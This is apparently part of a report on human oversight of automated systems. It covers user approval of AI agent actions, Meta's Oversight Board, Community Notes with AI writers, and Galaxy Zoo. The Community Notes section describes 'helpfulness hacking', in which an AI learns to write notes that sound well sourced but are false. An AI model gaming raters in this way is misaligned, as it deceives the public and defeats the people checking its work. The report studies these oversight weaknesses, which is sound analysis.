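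| What the user sees | Harmful actions shown, out of 100 | Harmful actions caught | Time per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 300 requests | 100 | 7 | 50 minutes |
| A random tenth | 10 | 2 | 5 minutes |
| A tenth chosen by a fair selection | 41 | 7 | 5 minutes |
| A tenth chosen by a good selection | 90 | 15 | 5 minutes |

The selection therefore has to include about 41% of the harmful actions for the user to catch as many as when shown everything. If it includes 90%, the user catches twice as many in a tenth of the time, but ten harmful actions still go ahead unseen and the user approves another 75.

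The user might catch more harmful actions by spending the saved time on closer review. With the good selection, a user who refused 60% of the harmful actions shown, roughly the rate in Yan's study, would catch 54 instead of 15. But Yan's results give little reason to expect this improvement from fewer requests alone. A second group in that study saw only ten of the 18 actions, including all seven unwanted ones. They spent 12 seconds on each request instead of eight, but blocked 53.9% of the unwanted actions, no better than the group that saw all 18. The day may have been too short for fatigue to affect either group.

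To be useful, the selection of which actions need the user's approval has to be based on what each action will do, because a command's name can hide its effect. If one request in 1,000 is harmful and the user sees only a tenth of the requests, including every harmful one, 99% of those will still be harmless, so the user will still say "yes" almost every time.

A sandbox is a simple way to select which actions need the user's approval. In OpenAI's snapshot, it cut these to 7.2% of all actions. However, it sorts actions by where they happen, and it works only if the user can repair any damage inside the sandbox. Some developers now also let a model handle some approvals.

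### Remedies that researchers have tested

Users can save attention by setting rules in advance. A third group in Yan's study chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. This group blocked only about 40% of the unwanted actions, around 20 percentage points less than people who approved each action separately.

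Participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which left those decisions to the user. Users had personally approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead. "Never" rules, however, blocked 31 actions without needing the user's attention at the time. Yan recruited part of this group later instead of assigning everyone at random, so some of the difference may come from who took part.

Another approach is to assume that people will click without reading, and limit what the click can do. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) tested this with 16 users, 13 of whom said they choose "Always Allow" just to get rid of requests. In the redesigned version, that permission applied only within a specific boundary, while in the ordinary version it gave the agent unrestricted use of a tool. People used the narrower option more, which reduced later requests without giving the agent unrestricted access.

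Better displays have had mixed results. In a test of *AgentGUI* (2026), eight people answered questions about an agent's output 74 seconds faster than with an ordinary display. But understanding a run quickly is different from finding its mistakes. In the three studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people missed errors in long lists of steps, and a redesigned display made them more confident, especially when they were wrong. The common split screen, with the agent's plan on one side and its live actions on the other, can also divide attention. Eight participants in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* described switching between the two sides and often missing actions as they did so.

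The timing of an approval request may matter as much as its appearance. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhou and colleagues in which 48 participants preferred to confirm work at intermediate points instead of only at the end, when an early mistake may mean starting again. Users can review a plan even earlier, and a single decision then covers many actions. Schulz reports in *The productivity impact of coding agents* that experienced Cursor users write more plans before coding. However, approving a plan gives the user little protection if the agent can depart from it without asking again.

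Changes like these may do more to keep users from encountering bad actions than to help users recognize them. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) describes a comparison of ways to oversee computer-use agents, in which the choice of method affected how often users encountered problematic actions more than it affected their ability to correct them.

Interface changes can also make oversight less dull. Faas and colleagues followed university tutors, who found reviewing conversations more stimulating once they could filter them and choose where to focus.

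Mitchell and colleagues suggest testing overseers' attention by planting known errors in an agent's work. This would measure attention without relying on how careful people say they are, and an employer could give someone who missed an error a break or more training. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge the risk that the same records could end up in a performance review.

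## A council reviewing automated moderation: Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board reviews a few dozen of the company's moderation decisions a year and can spend three months on one. A person who approves an AI agent's commands, by contrast, may get hundreds of requests a day and spend a few seconds on each.

Meta, called Facebook until 2021, runs Facebook, Instagram and Threads. It announced the Oversight Board in 2018. *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, the Board's report on its first five years, says people inside the company had accepted that executives alone should not make such consequential decisions about speech. The Board is a council, like the panels of senior radiologists in Aberdeen.

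The Board can order Meta to restore a post or take it down. It describes these orders as binding unless carrying them out could break the law (Oversight Board, 2024). It can also recommend changes to Meta's rules and software. Meta may reject a recommendation, but it must reply publicly to each one within 60 days.

In the grid, the first power makes the Board a council that confirms, but only after Meta has removed the post or left it up. The second is closest to "humans advise", except that the Board advises the company that runs the machine and does not advise on individual decisions.

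### From an appeal to a ruling

The Oversight Board's *Rulebook for Case Review and Policy Guidance* (2024) sets out the standard procedure:

1. A user who has exhausted Meta's own appeals asks the Board to review a post, or Meta refers a difficult case.
2. The Board's staff filter the appeals and draw up a longlist. A committee of Board members cuts it to a shortlist.
3. Meta's lawyers may strike out ineligible cases, such as those where a review could expose the company to criminal liability.
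4. The committee chooses from what is left, by majority vote if it cannot agree.
5. Five members form a panel, including at least one from the region that the post mainly affects. They read the file, question Meta and may invite public comments.
6. The panel deliberates. It aims for consensus, but a majority is enough, and every member has to vote.
7. The whole Board reviews the panel's draft. A majority can send the case to a new panel.
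8. The Board publishes the decision and Meta carries it out, within seven days under a commitment that Facebook (2020) made before the Board began work.

Under the Oversight Board's bylaws (2025), a majority of the full Board can also override the committee's choice of cases.

The vote in step 7 can catch a weak argument, but it is not an independent second judgment because the other members read the panel's reasoning before they vote. The panel and the other members also depend on a case history that Meta supplies, and Meta may decline some of the panel's requests for more information. A misleading history can therefore mislead both groups.

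The target for a standard decision is 90 days. Under the Rulebook, this period starts when the Board receives the case, but Reuters reported a bylaw change under which it starts when the Board assigns the case to a panel. The second method excludes the time an appeal spends waiting to be selected.

Two other routes skip the full Board's vote. In urgent cases, a panel decides alone in between 48 hours and 30 days, according to Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board will take on more cases and make decisions faster*. If Meta admits its mistake after the Board picks a case, a panel can issue a summary decision, for which the Board does not consider public comments.

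Meta can also ask for a policy advisory opinion on a general question. A panel drafts the opinion, and the full Board votes on it. The Rulebook sets no overall deadline for these opinions, and the period for public comments alone lasts at least 21 days.

### The breast-cancer post

In October 2020 a user in Brazil posted a pink picture on Instagram for "Pink October", a campaign to raise awareness of breast cancer. It contained eight photographs of symptoms, five of which showed uncovered nipples. A classifier, in this case software trained to identify nudity, removed the post without human involvement. Meta's rules generally ban such photographs but allow them for breast-cancer awareness, so the removal broke the company's own rules.

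According to the Oversight Board's *Breast cancer symptoms and nudity*, the user appealed to Meta and then to the Board, which announced on 1 December that it would take the case. Meta then restored the post, saying that the removal was an error it had noticed only because of the Board. It argued that the Board had nothing left to decide because Meta and the user now agreed.

The Board ruled anyway, on 28 January 2021. It read its charter as requiring a disagreement only when the user runs out of internal appeals. If a later reversal could end a case, Meta could avoid review of any mistake by correcting it after the Board pointed it out. The correction also came too late for the user, because the awareness month was over.

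Meta asked the Board to judge only the outcome, regardless of whether a person or a machine had produced it, but the Board considered the method much of the problem. It applied a test from international human rights law, under which a limit on speech needs clear rules, a legitimate aim, and means that are necessary and proportionate. The Board found that Meta had a legitimate aim but that its rules were unclear, because Instagram's guidelines did not mention the exception for breast-cancer awareness. It also found that the means were not necessary and proportionate, because Meta had relied on automation without adequate safeguards. The Board added that inaccurate software would probably harm women more than men, since the rules treat male and female nipples differently.

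The Board accepted that Meta needs automation to find posts that may break its rules, and did not ask for a person to approve every removal. It recommended that Meta:

- get better at detecting the text in images, so that awareness posts are not flagged by mistake;
- tell users which rule they have broken and whether automation took the action;
- let users appeal to a person against an automated removal;
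- audit a representative sample of automated removals;
- publish the number of automated removals and the share that human reviewers reverse.

In its February 2021 reply, given in *Case on breast cancer symptoms and nudity*, Meta committed to improving detection and clarifying its guidelines, but said it was still assessing whether it could guarantee human appeals, tell users about automation or publish the reversal figures. The reply has no entry for the audit.

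Meta also disputed the Board's finding that the error occurred because the software failed to recognize the words "Breast Cancer" in the picture. Meta said the software cannot allow every image containing those words, because people add them to forbidden images to evade detection, and that it had been trained on few genuine awareness posts. Five people can decide whether a post belongs on Instagram by discussing it, but finding out why a classifier failed requires testing it on many posts.

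The council's advice led Meta to have a human confirm some removals that its software would previously have made automatically. Meta's *Enabling Users to Raise Awareness for Breast Cancer* reports that the company improved recognition of breast-cancer context in July 2021. In 30 days of early 2023, this contributed to sending 2,500 posts to human reviewers instead of removing them automatically. The Oversight Board gives a figure of 1,000 posts in 28 days of the same year, and the two may have measured different periods. Neither figure shows how many of the posts the reviewers left up.

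Meta took longer to change its notices to users. It began in 2024 to tell them which specific policy it believes they have broken. This helps users write an appeal, but it does not show whether a person or a machine made the decision.

### One appeal in 8,600

The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025), which has the latest full-year figures, shows that the Board received 558,235 appeals in 2024, a third more than in 2023. It issued 65 decisions (32 standard, 31 summary and two expedited), or about one for every 8,600 appeals. Excluding summary decisions, it issued about one for every 16,400.

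More panels would not solve this. If panels of five had decided all 65 cases, each of the Board's 21 members would have sat on about 15 in the year. For the Board to hear even one appeal in a hundred, each member would have to sit on about 1,330 cases a year, or more than three a day.

Social Media Today reports that the Board overturned around 90% of the decisions it reviewed in 2023. This figure does not measure Meta's overall error rate, because the Board chooses its cases and its summary decisions cover only posts on which Meta has already reversed its original decision.

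Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) estimates that Meta wrongly removes less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of posts produced each quarter. Even with only 100 billion posts, a rate of 0.1% would mean 100 million wrongful removals a quarter, and a rate of 0.01% would mean 10 million. The estimate is also a share of all posts, most of which nobody would consider removing, so it does not show how often a removal is a mistake.

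Restoring a few dozen posts a year makes no noticeable difference to errors on this scale. The Board can affect them only if a ruling changes what Meta does with other posts. A ruling can serve as precedent, since Meta has committed to assess whether it can apply each one to identical posts in a similar context. The Board can also use a ruling to advise Meta on its rules and software.

The Board's advice can matter more than its ruling, as a case about a cartoon of police violence in Colombia shows. A human reviewer had wrongly judged that the cartoon broke the rules, and Meta had added it to a bank of banned images. Software then removed every copy that anyone posted. An order to restore one post would not stop the software from removing other copies unless Meta also took the cartoon out of the bank. The Board urged Meta to recheck banked images when many users appeal successfully, and Meta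 has since built a tool that detects sudden rises in wrongly banked content.

The Board also measures some effects itself. "Shaheed", an Arabic word often translated as "martyr", once led to more removals than any other single word. After Meta took the Board's advice and relaxed its rule on the word, the number of widely viewed posts containing it rose by 19.5%. This compares two periods without a control group, so news events could account for some of the rise.

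### How much of the advice Meta follows

Meta and the Board publish very different success rates for the recommendations, depending on what they count.

| What counts as success | Share of recommendations |
|---|---|
| Published information shows full implementation | 60 of 317 (19%) |
| Published information shows full or partial implementation | 107 of 317 (34%) |
| Meta has implemented it, is working on it or says it already does it | 74% of 317 |
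| Meta has committed to implement it or explore whether it can | 80% of 326 |

The first three rows are the Board's figures from August 2025, and the last is Meta's from the end of that year. The Board claims in its five-year report that Meta "has implemented 75%", which is hard to reconcile with its own count, where the nearest figure includes unfinished work. The 19% is probably too low, because Meta may have made changes without publishing proof. Meta had also declined 46 recommendations, 12 of them after studying whether they were feasible, and had left out or reworded another 26.

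### Is the council worth having?

The Board defends its role by pointing to the reasons it gives, its diversity and its independence. It gives users whose posts it reviews a full explanation, which an automated notice cannot provide. Its members come from seven world regions, and it had received more than 11,000 public comments by late 2025. It can also ask Meta questions that no other outside body can, although it concedes that it "never gets as much access or influence as it would like".

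These strengths are of little direct use to the hundreds of thousands of people whose appeals the Board does not hear. Appeals Centre Europe, which reviews disputes between platforms and their users in the European Union, handles far more cases. It received over 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026 and disagreed with the platform in 59% of those where it could see the content. But its decisions are not binding. RTÉ reports that by August 2025 Meta had carried out only about half of the centre's decisions against it to which it had responded. The Board has more authority but hears far fewer cases, a tradeoff that makes sense only if its rulings also affect other posts.

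The choice of cases therefore matters a great deal. Lawfare notes that the committee gives priority to cases that could affect many users. That suits a body that works through precedent, but someone with an ordinary grievance has almost no chance of a hearing. Meta can also exclude cases on legal grounds, which gives it a say in what the Board may review. The Board's staff keep statistics on these exclusions, which at least makes it possible to notice abuse. Each panel must include a member from the region a post "primarily affects", but Just Security's *Facebook Bylaws for Takedown Oversight Board* points out that it is unclear which region this is when, for example, an American writes about a politician in Central Asia.

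Delay is harder to answer. Expedited review exists for emergencies, but the Board used it only twice in 2024.

One objection is that Meta pays for its own overseer. Meta puts the money into an irrevocable trust, so it cannot take the money back if it dislikes a ruling, but the trust does not protect future payments. A company can weaken a council by cutting its funding or referring fewer cases, even if it obeys every ruling. In *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*, Board co-chair Carozza announced that the Board has funding through 2028 and that Meta will keep referring cases. Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* cites unnamed sources who say that Meta cut the funding significantly in 2026, has signalled further cuts, and may stop paying after 2028, and that its referrals have slowed.

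### Late 2026: more automation and a wider remit

Meta is automating more of its moderation, and in March 2026 it reported that it was beginning to deploy more advanced AI systems to enforce its rules. Carozza argues that the Board keeps "meaningful human judgement" in an increasingly automated process. The Board can shape the rules these systems apply, but it makes only a few dozen decisions a year, too few to check the systems' work.

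Even so, the Board's remit is growing. Meta has asked it for advice on bringing Community Notes, which lets users add context to posts, to more countries. The Board is also reviewing Meta's decisions to disable whole accounts in a pilot program. MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process* (2026) reports that the Board raised concerns about due process in one such case.

In October 2026 the board's co-chairs issued a statement on Meta's handling of political accounts (Oversight Board, 2026). Meta had wrongly acted against an Instagram account of the American protest movement "No Kings" and, during Brazil's election campaign, against advertising accounts linked to the country's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva. According to *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement* (Combs, 2026), Meta blamed technical glitches for the removal.

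IANS's *Oversight Board criticises Meta over election-related moderation errors* (2026) reports that the Board asked why the accounts were not in Meta's cross-check programme, which gives prominent accounts extra human review before Meta acts. The Board had criticised that programme for favouring powerful users. But a campaign or an awareness month can end before a 90-day review does, and a person who checks a removal in advance can prevent harm that a council can only criticise afterwards.

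## A crowd rating notes written by people and AI: Community Notes

Community Notes lets users of X, formerly Twitter, add short corrections to misleading posts. Volunteers propose the notes and other volunteers rate them. A note becomes public only if raters who usually disagree with one another support it. The raters judge the same kind of content as Meta's Oversight Board, but they do not meet to discuss it and receive tens of thousands of notes a month.

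Since September 2025, AI systems have also been writing notes. By June 2026, a single AI writer was producing about half of the notes the public saw. People still do all the rating, so for AI-written notes, a crowd confirms a machine's proposals.

### From a proposal to a published note

1. A contributor picks a post that seems misleading and proposes a note. People earn the right to write by first rating other notes well.
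2. Other contributors rate the note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful", and can tick reasons.
3. An algorithm turns the ratings into a score. X publishes both the code and the data.
4. A note with a high score appears under the post for everyone. One with a very low score gets the status "not helpful". All others stay at "needs more ratings", where only contributors can see them.
5. New ratings can change the status later.

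X says on its help page that its teams cannot edit notes, and that a note does not cause X to remove the post. The public never sees a note that nobody rates, so the raters are a gate in Baum and Laux's sense.

### The score

Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, a paper written partly by X's own staff, give the central formula:

predicted rating = *μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ

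- *μ* is a general constant, which reflects how readily raters as a whole call notes helpful.
- *i*ᵤ is the leniency of this rater.
- *i*ₙ is the helpfulness of this note, and it decides whether the note appears.
- *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ are the viewpoint scores of the rater and the note. If both are positive or both negative, their product raises the predicted rating. If they have opposite signs, it lowers it.

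A "helpful" rating counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. The algorithm looks for the values that best reproduce the ratings people gave. The viewpoint scores come only from who tends to agree with whom, not from any information entered about raters' politics. However, Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, note that negative scores largely match left-leaning raters and positive scores right-leaning ones.

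The formula can attribute a note's support to its helpfulness or to a match of viewpoints. The algorithm decides between them by penalizing large values, with a penalty five times higher for helpfulness and leniency than for viewpoint. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) explains that this attributes as much of the ratings as possible to viewpoint, leaving only the remainder to count as helpfulness.

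As of November 2026, a note needs a helpfulness of at least 0.40 and a viewpoint score between −0.5 and 0.5, according to *Needs More Ratings* (2026). It must also pass other checks, such as a minimum surplus of helpful over unhelpful ratings. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) states that a note counts as "not helpful" if its score is −0.08 or lower.

Suppose 100 people rate each of two notes. Left-leaning raters have a viewpoint score of −1 and right-leaning raters have a score of +1. All raters are equally lenient (*i*ᵤ = 0), and the general constant is 0.2. We leave out the penalty for now to keep the arithmetic simple.

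| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning raters who call it helpful | 76 of 80 (95%) | 35 of 50 (70%) |
| Right-leaning raters who call it helpful | 2 of 20 (10%) | 35 of 50 (70%) |
| All raters who call it helpful | 78 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| Viewpoint score | −0.425 | 0 |
| Helpfulness | 0.325 | 0.50 |
| Does it appear? | No | Yes |

For note A, the formula has to produce 0.95 on the left and 0.10 on the right. So 0.2 + *i*ₙ − *f*ₙ = 0.95 and 0.2 + *i*ₙ + *f*ₙ = 0.10, which gives *i*ₙ = 0.325 and *f*ₙ = −0.425. Helpfulness is the midpoint between the two groups' averages, minus the constant, regardless of the groups' sizes. If another 100 left-leaning raters called note A helpful, its overall approval would rise to 89%, but its helpfulness would only reach 0.339. *Needs More Ratings* points out that in the real algorithm, one more supporter from the note's own side can even lower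 the score.

The rule can be seen as a remedy for errors that people with the same outlook tend to share, but it doesn't protect against a mistake that both sides make.

The penalty also holds back notes with few ratings. *Needs More Ratings* expresses a note's score as *i*ₙ = *r* × *k* / (*k* + *λ*), where *r* is the helpfulness the note would approach with unlimited ratings, *k* is the number of ratings and *λ* is the strength of the penalty. If *λ* were 5, note B would score 0.48 with 100 ratings and appear, but with the same approval from only ten raters it would score 0.33 and stay hidden.

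### What an AI writer has to do

X opened the programme to AI writers through an interface that anyone can apply to use. Under the rules described in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a new AI writer first submits 50 notes. Software checks that the links work, that the notes aren't abusive, and that they address the post's claims without adding opinion. Of 65 accounts that started this process, 32 went on to submit notes for people to rate. Raters see these notes labelled as AI-generated.

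People can write a note on any post at any time, but AI writers must choose from lists of posts where users have requested a note or asked X's chatbot Grok whether the post is true.

The largest AI writer is the Community Writer, which the programme's own team at SpaceXAI built and runs. It uses two versions of Grok to research and draft notes. Other models then predict whether raters will like each draft and discard most of the drafts. Much of the selection therefore happens before any rater is involved. Over 28 days in June 2026, the longest list of posts contained 682,889 posts. The software flagged 116,649 of them as worth attention, drafted notes for 76,787 and submitted notes for 8,981, and 946 of those posts received a published note from the Community Writer.

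The crowd can confirm only the notes it receives, and nobody reviews the posts that the software skips. Of the posts on that list for which people wrote a successful note, the software had skipped about a quarter at the start. A human writer can still add a note to a skipped post, but only by noticing the post independently.

AI's share of notes has grown fast. Columbia Journalism Review reported that, at an early stage, eight AI accounts wrote 5% to 10% of the notes visible each day.

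| Period | AI writers counted | Share of proposed notes | Share of published notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 to March 2026 | All 24 active accounts | 7.4% | 13.9% |
| First three weeks of May 2026 | Eight accounts | Not reported | 50.3% |
| June 2026 | The Community Writer alone | 41% | 52% |

The first row comes from R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, the second from the news site Indicator, and the third from Miller and colleagues.

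### Do raters prefer the AI's notes?

The R Street Institute found that 18.0% of AI notes were published, compared with 8.9% of human notes. Li and Bakker found the reverse with their own AI writer, which had 13% of its notes published, compared with 18% of human notes on the same posts.

Much of the conflict comes from which posts each comparison covers. The 8.9% includes every human note, even those on posts that hardly anyone reads. Li and Bakker looked only at posts that users had already flagged, where human notes succeeded twice as often. So part of the AI writers' high success rate comes from being given promising posts. But Li and Bakker's AI usually wrote its notes late. On posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came first. The typical human note collected 51 ratings and the typical AI note 22, and the formula holds back notes with few ratings.

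To get around this, Li and Bakker compared the individual ratings, 108,169 in total from 42,521 people. On a scale from 0 to 1, raters in the middle of the political spectrum scored AI notes about 0.10 higher than human ones, and left-leaning raters did nearly the same. Among right-leaning raters, the advantage was only about 0.01. Li and Bakker describe the AI notes as better received across the political spectrum, which is correct on average but overstates the advantage among right-leaning raters. When they recalculated helpfulness using only people who had rated every note on a post, AI notes still scored higher, at 0.21 against 0.18.

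Raters also complain about different things in AI notes than in human notes. In R Street's data, half of the people who rated an AI note unhelpful said the post did not need a note, compared with 42% for human notes. One AI note correctly identified where a meme character came from but missed that the post was a joke. Raters accused AI notes of bias or speculation less often than human notes.

### Late notes and notes that never appear

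Miller and colleagues cite two studies of published notes' effects. Slaughter and colleagues found that reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared. Chuai and colleagues estimated that notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by an average of 62%, and found that the odds of an author deleting such a post roughly doubled. Both studies predate AI note writers. Nobody has yet measured whether an AI's note slows a post's spread as much as a person's, though there is no obvious reason the same text would work differently.

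A note can only reduce the spread that happens after it appears. According to R Street Institute, the median note that reached a verdict took 6.0 hours to do so if an AI wrote it and 6.3 hours if a person did, and one in ten took about two days. These figures don't include the time it takes to notice the post. Half the posts on the Community Writer's longest list were more than three hours old when they were added. The Community Writer still submitted the first note on 60% of the posts that it and another writer both addressed, but writing notes faster doesn't speed up the rating.

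Most notes never get a verdict. At the end of the seven months R Street studied, 71.5% of AI notes and 79.5% of human notes still needed more ratings. R Street classed 7,040 of the AI notes as under-reviewed and projected that 6,193 of them would have been published if enough people had rated them.

That projection is probably too high. It assumes that unrated notes are as good as rated ones, but contributors often skip notes they don't find useful. It also counts the notes raters would find helpful, which are not necessarily the accurate ones. The number of accurate notes that stay hidden is therefore unknown, but it must be large because so many notes are undecided.

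More ratings would not get all of the undecided notes published. R Street's figures imply that about 15,500 undecided AI notes, more than twice the number that were under-reviewed, went unpublished because too much of their support came from one side. Miller and colleagues' count for June 2026 suggests that a lack of ratings is a bigger part of the problem, since 54% of all undecided notes had fewer than ten ratings, and ten is in effect the minimum for publication. Either way, a correct note about a bitterly disputed claim is among the least likely to appear. Only 5.7% of human notes on politics were published, compared with 15.8% of AI notes.

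### Too many notes to rate

Before the first AI writer started, Li and colleagues warned that AI could produce more notes than volunteers can rate. X mainly addresses this with a daily quota based on a writer's hit rate, which is the number of published notes minus the number rated "not helpful", divided by all the notes counted. A writer with 14 notes published and 4 rated "not helpful" out of 100 has a hit rate of 10% and may submit up to 50 notes a day, while a writer with a hit rate of 20% may submit up to 500.

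So far this has worked better than the warning suggested. R Street Institute calculates that volunteers submitted 304 ratings on AI notes for each one published, and 908 on human notes for each one published. In June 2026, the Community Writer's notes received 22% of all ratings and made up 52% of published notes.

Some of that efficiency comes from deleting notes early. The Community Writer checks incoming ratings every minute and can withdraw a note after as few as three. This saves later raters the effort, but three people can get a note deleted before anyone from the other side has looked at it.

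More human involvement requires more ratings. In February 2026, X introduced Collaborative Notes, in which an AI drafts a note, contributors rate it and suggest changes, and the AI rewrites it. Here the crowd advises on the wording and then confirms the result. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) examined 19,146 versions of these notes. Feedback made the notes more helpful, especially when it challenged the draft's main claim. Yet they were published less often than notes written by people alone or AI alone, and a shortage of ratings was a major reason.

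R Street proposes sorting the backlog with AI raters, whose ratings would carry less weight than human ones. This would change who confirms notes, and an AI rater trained on the same past ratings as an AI writer could easily miss the writer's mistakes. Li and colleagues would prefer to reuse approved notes on similar posts so that each human judgment covers more posts, but it is difficult to decide which posts are similar enough.

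### Persuasive but wrong

Raters judge whether a note is helpful, but few can check every source. Li and colleagues therefore warn of "helpfulness hacking", in which an AI learns to write notes that sound neutral and well sourced but are false. Mitchell and colleagues raise a similar concern about agents trained on their users' approvals.

The Community Writer's design exposes it to this risk, because its developers trained it on what raters had liked and filter its drafts by predicted success. They have added some protection, including a filter that compares images in the post with screenshots of the cited source and rejects a note that says a picture is old unless the source contains the same picture. The entry test for AI writers is weaker, because a link can work without supporting the claim.

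Li and colleagues also suggest giving raters one AI that argues against a note and another that defends it, so that raters can judge between them. They propose this as a research idea and report no results.

The best evidence on accuracy concerns older notes. Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Allen and colleagues, which found that 97% of the COVID-19 vaccine notes it examined were entirely accurate. A similar audit of AI notes would be more useful now than another count of how many raters approve of them, because raters would also approve of a false note if it were persuasive.

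### Coordinated rating

Columbia Journalism Review reports that Shadow of Ezra, a Telegram channel with more than 160,000 subscribers, asked its followers to rate a note as unhelpful after the note corrected a false claim the channel had spread about Jacqueline Kennedy. The note had reached "helpful" status in about three hours but lost it about a day later. Researchers found at least twenty other such appeals by this channel and another.

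The formula makes it plausible that the appeal caused the reversal, though the timing does not prove it. If 25 more right-leaning raters joined the 100 who rated note B in the example and all called it unhelpful, approval on the right would drop from 70% to 47% and the note's helpfulness from 0.50 to 0.38, below the threshold. By contrast, 100 extra supporters from one side barely changed note A's helpfulness. Because the rule needs both sides to agree, one side can block a note far more easily than it can push one through.

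Simulations in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) support the same conclusion, since a minority of hostile raters could suppress helpful notes. The simulations test the central algorithm, but X has further defences. *Gaming Consensus* (2026) lists some of these, including software that detects accounts that rate together, predictions of which notes are likely to lose their status, and a waiting period to gather more ratings before a note appears. The waiting period adds protection but further delays notes, which are already slow to appear.

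### Fewer human writers

Volunteers may lose interest if an AI has usually written the note already. Indicator counted only 30,000 to 40,000 people a month who wrote at least one note in 2024, and the top 1% of writers produced almost a third of the helpful notes. The number of monthly writers mostly declined in 2025, but the decline began before AI writers arrived.

The R Street Institute found that people wrote a steady 54,000 to 70,000 notes a month through March 2026 and concluded that AI was not displacing them. But its data end just before AI's share of published notes rose to half.

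Miller and colleagues also call AI notes an addition to human work. Of the posts with a published note in June, 42% had notes only from AI and 30% only from people. They take the 42% as a sign that people saw the AI's note and felt no need to write another. That may be so, but some of those people might have written a good note if the AI had not written one first.

Their other figures show that the number of notes published each day rose by 86% between the start of September 2025, when people wrote all of them, and September 2026. If AI still wrote at least 52% of them, as the Community Writer did in June, people wrote at most 0.48 × 1.86, or about 0.89 times as many as before. By this rough estimate, most of the AI's notes added to the total instead of replacing human notes, but people published at least a tenth fewer notes than before.

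Human writers also have strengths that AI writers lack, such as local knowledge and the ability to recognize jokes, and they can cover posts that have no AI-written notes. Indicator has objected that a few bots now determine which topics and languages get notes. Keith Coleman, X's head of product, replied that "people clearly value notes from AI writers". The ratings support Coleman, but raters can only choose among notes that have already been written.

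## Crowds that advise a machine: Galaxy Zoo and preference training

Galaxy Zoo's volunteers only supply information, whereas raters on Community Notes can keep a note from appearing. Since 2007, the volunteers have answered questions about galaxies in telescope images, such as whether a galaxy is smooth or has spiral arms. Software turns their answers into catalogues that astronomers use to study how galaxies form. Galaxy Zoo reassures newcomers that it is "not a big deal to get a few wrong", because others will classify the same images.

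At first a fixed rule combined the votes. A galaxy got a class, such as elliptical (smooth and rounded) or clockwise spiral, if at least ten people had voted and 80% of them agreed. Experts agreed with the result in more than 90% of cases. But this took an average of 44 votes per galaxy in one large sample, and many went to galaxies that software could have classified with less help.

### Is one more vote worth asking for?

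Kamar, Hacker and Horvitz (2012), in *Combining Human and Machine Intelligence in Large-scale Crowdsourcing*, designed a system called CrowdSynth that asks for another vote only if the expected improvement is worth more than the vote costs:

1. One model predicts the galaxy's class from 453 features that software extracts from the image, the votes so far and the track records of the people who cast them.
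2. Another model predicts how the next volunteer would vote.
3. A planner uses both predictions to estimate how much more votes would improve the answer.
4. If the improvement is worth more than the cost, the system asks another person. Otherwise it outputs the likeliest class.

Suppose there are only two classes, spiral and elliptical. A correct answer is worth $1, a wrong one is worth nothing, and each vote costs 1 cent. Volunteers are right 80% of the time, and the software gives a 70% chance that the galaxy is a spiral. If the system stops now and answers "spiral", the answer is worth 70 cents on average. If it asks one more person, that person will vote either "spiral" or "elliptical".

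| Next vote | Chance of this vote | Best answer afterwards | Chance that the answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiral | 62% | Spiral | 90% |
| Elliptical | 38% | Elliptical | 63% |

On average, the answer would then be right 80% of the time and worth 80 cents. The vote costs 1 cent and adds 10 cents of value, so the system should ask for it.

Suppose the software starts at 90% for spiral. One more vote cannot change the answer, because spiral would still be more likely even after a vote for elliptical, so a planner that looked only one vote ahead would stop. But two elliptical votes in a row would change the answer, and this possibility is worth 2.8 cents on average. The system needs the second vote only if the first is for elliptical, which keeps the expected cost to about 1.3 cents. Asking is therefore still worthwhile.

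Real cases can require looking much further ahead. Kamar and colleagues found that for some galaxies, even ten identical votes in a row would not change the system's answer. Their planner therefore simulates 2,000 possible sequences of future votes and averages the results.

The test of CrowdSynth replayed 44,350 recorded votes on 1,000 galaxies. An answer counted as accurate if it matched the verdict of the 80% rule on all the votes, so the test measured how well the system could predict the crowd's verdict, including when the crowd would fail to agree. CrowdSynth reached 95% accuracy with 23% of the votes, or about ten per galaxy, and with 47% it was as accurate as with all of them. When votes were expensive, no version of the planner did better than never asking for any.

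The worked example also assumes that volunteers make independent mistakes. Kamar warns in *Directions in Hybrid Intelligence* that methods for correcting individual errors can fail when something about the task misleads everyone. In Galaxy Zoo, a spiral galaxy can look smooth to every volunteer because it is far away, and collecting more votes does not correct that error.

### Choosing which galaxies people see

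Galaxy Zoo now uses Zoobot, a neural network trained on volunteers' answers from earlier projects. Pearson, Dickinson and colleagues (2025), in *Galaxy Zoo*, describe how Zoobot selected images for Cosmic Dawn, a project that ran from October 2022 to May 2023. At least 40 volunteers classified each of the first 16,671 images, and the team trained Zoobot on their votes. For each of the other 30,676 images, Zoobot predicted what share of volunteers would choose each answer. An image left the queue if Zoobot predicted with 90% confidence that fewer than a fifth of volunteers would report a disc or other features. The team retrained Zoobot every week on all the votes so far.

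This rule removes galaxies that are probably featureless, which also keeps volunteers from getting bored. Unlike CrowdSynth, it doesn't weigh the effort each vote takes. Zoobot removed 77.8% of the images early, 528 of them before anyone had voted. The average image needed 14 votes instead of 40, which saved about 800,000 votes.

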